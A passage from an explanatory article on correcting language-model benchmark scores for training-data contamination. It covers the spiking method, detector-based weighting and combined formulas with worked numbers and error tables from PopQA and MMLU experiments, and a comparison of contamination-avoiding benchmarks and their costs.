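weighting:    Σ (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ  /  Σ (1 − cᵢ)
combined:     (1/n) × Σ [cᵢ × pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ]
```

Weighting reduces the influence of questions that the model has probably seen. The combined version keeps their influence but replaces most of the suspicious result with a prediction. Here is an invented test with four questions:

| Question | Result (y) | Probably seen (c) | Predicted without exposure (p) | Contribution to combined score |
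|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The uncorrected score is 50%. Weighting gives (0.1 + 0.9) / 2.8, or about 36%, and the combined version gives 1.30 / 4, or about 33%. Most of the correction comes from the first question, a hard one that the model had probably seen.

### How well the correction works

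Wei and colleagues tested the method on the Hubble models, where the true score is that of an otherwise identical model trained without the inserted questions. The detectors worked better when the training data contained more copies of a question. For PopQA questions inserted once, a detector ranked an inserted question above an unseen one about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to about 70% for questions inserted 16 times and 99% for those inserted 64 or 256 times.

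The next table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of each corrected PopQA score when 30% of the questions are exposed. The score in the last row is the average of the predictions pᵢ, which here come from a Qwen3 model, and does not use the evaluated model's actual results.

| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2.4 | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| Weighting | 1.3 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
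| Combined | 1.1 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Predictions only | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Weighting left an error of 18.2 points even where the detector ranked questions almost perfectly. Good ranking isn't enough, because the formula uses the probabilities themselves. If exposure raised accuracy on the copied questions by 80 points, an error of this size means that they kept roughly two thirds of the weight of unseen ones:

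```
0.3 × 0.69 / (0.3 × 0.69 + 0.7) × 80 ≈ 18 points
```

The detector must therefore have given many heavily copied questions too low a probability.

On MMLU, the combined method reduced an error of 13.1 points to 1.8 when the copied questions were a random selection. When only hard questions had many copies, the uncorrected error was 29.2 points, which weighting reduced to 22.3 and the combined method to 15.4. Weighting helps little here because it removes the hard questions along with the copies, which leaves a test that is too easy.

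Using only the predictions worked best on PopQA, but the error depends heavily on which other model makes them. With predictions from Llama 3.1, the error for heavily copied questions was 11.9 points instead of 1.4. Fitting the predictions also requires several hundred unseen questions, and a developer who has that many could test the model on them and publish the result instead.

The detector needs far less, because about ten spiked questions are enough to fit its two numbers, and they can come from a different benchmark. A detector fitted to inserted Wikipedia passages reduced the error of weighting on heavily copied PopQA questions to 5.8 points. For questions with a single copy, it increased the error from 2.4 to 5.5 points, so a developer who suspects only light exposure may do better to leave the score uncorrected.

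### Who could use spiking

The method is mainly for model developers, because only someone who controls the training can insert the questions. Some developers might agree to do so. Wei and colleagues mention that the developers of Apertus, an open model, deliberately inserted texts to study what it memorised. Outside auditors could also apply the correction if the developer published the list of spiked questions and the auditors could obtain the model's probabilities for each question. Benchmark makers can give developers unpublished questions to insert, but they can't correct a finished commercial model's scores on their own.

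The experiments cover only exact copies. Training on a translated or reworded question might improve a model's score without raising the detector's estimate of how familiar the model is with the original text. Spiking also doesn't correct for exposure to the underlying facts. That is appropriate for a closed-book test such as PopQA, but not for a reading test.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it does about exposure | Facts it can use | Quality of the answers |
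|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a start date | Avoids item and fact exposure until newer models learn the facts | Recent changes with dates and a supporting article | Checkers accepted 96.7%, judged by the article |
| Differences between snapshots | The same, except for old facts that editors entered late | Recent additions with one stored answer | A second true answer may be missing |
| Simulated worlds | Avoid item and fact exposure while the world is new | None about the real world | Complete if a program derives answers and documents from one database |
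| Spiking | Corrects for copied questions | All facts in the original benchmark | Unchanged |

Using only new facts to prevent contamination reduces coverage the most. AntiLeakBench relies on start and end times, but Wikidata usually gives an award a single point in time, so the method misses most awards. LiveSearchBench could include a new award, but it requires each question to have only one answer in Wikidata. This rule excludes a winner who already has another award there, unless editors have marked the new one as preferred. It also excludes many people with long careers and favours those whose entries contain few facts.

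New facts are also harder to check, since editors have had little time to correct them. In MACE, about 2% of the awards and offices remained after filtering for popularity and checking for complete lists. If the same share of AntiLeakBench's 819 newer questions passed similar checks, only about 16 would remain. Dynamic-KGQA avoids this shortage by having a language model write new questions for each test, but an audit found only 45% of its sampled question-answer pairs correct.

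A program that simulates a world can generate as many questions as needed, all with known answers, but the scores measure only reading, searching and reasoning. Correcting scores by spiking keeps the original questions, including their faults. If 10% of PopQA's gold answers were wrong, even a perfect correction would give the score an unexposed model would have got with those wrong answers still used for grading.
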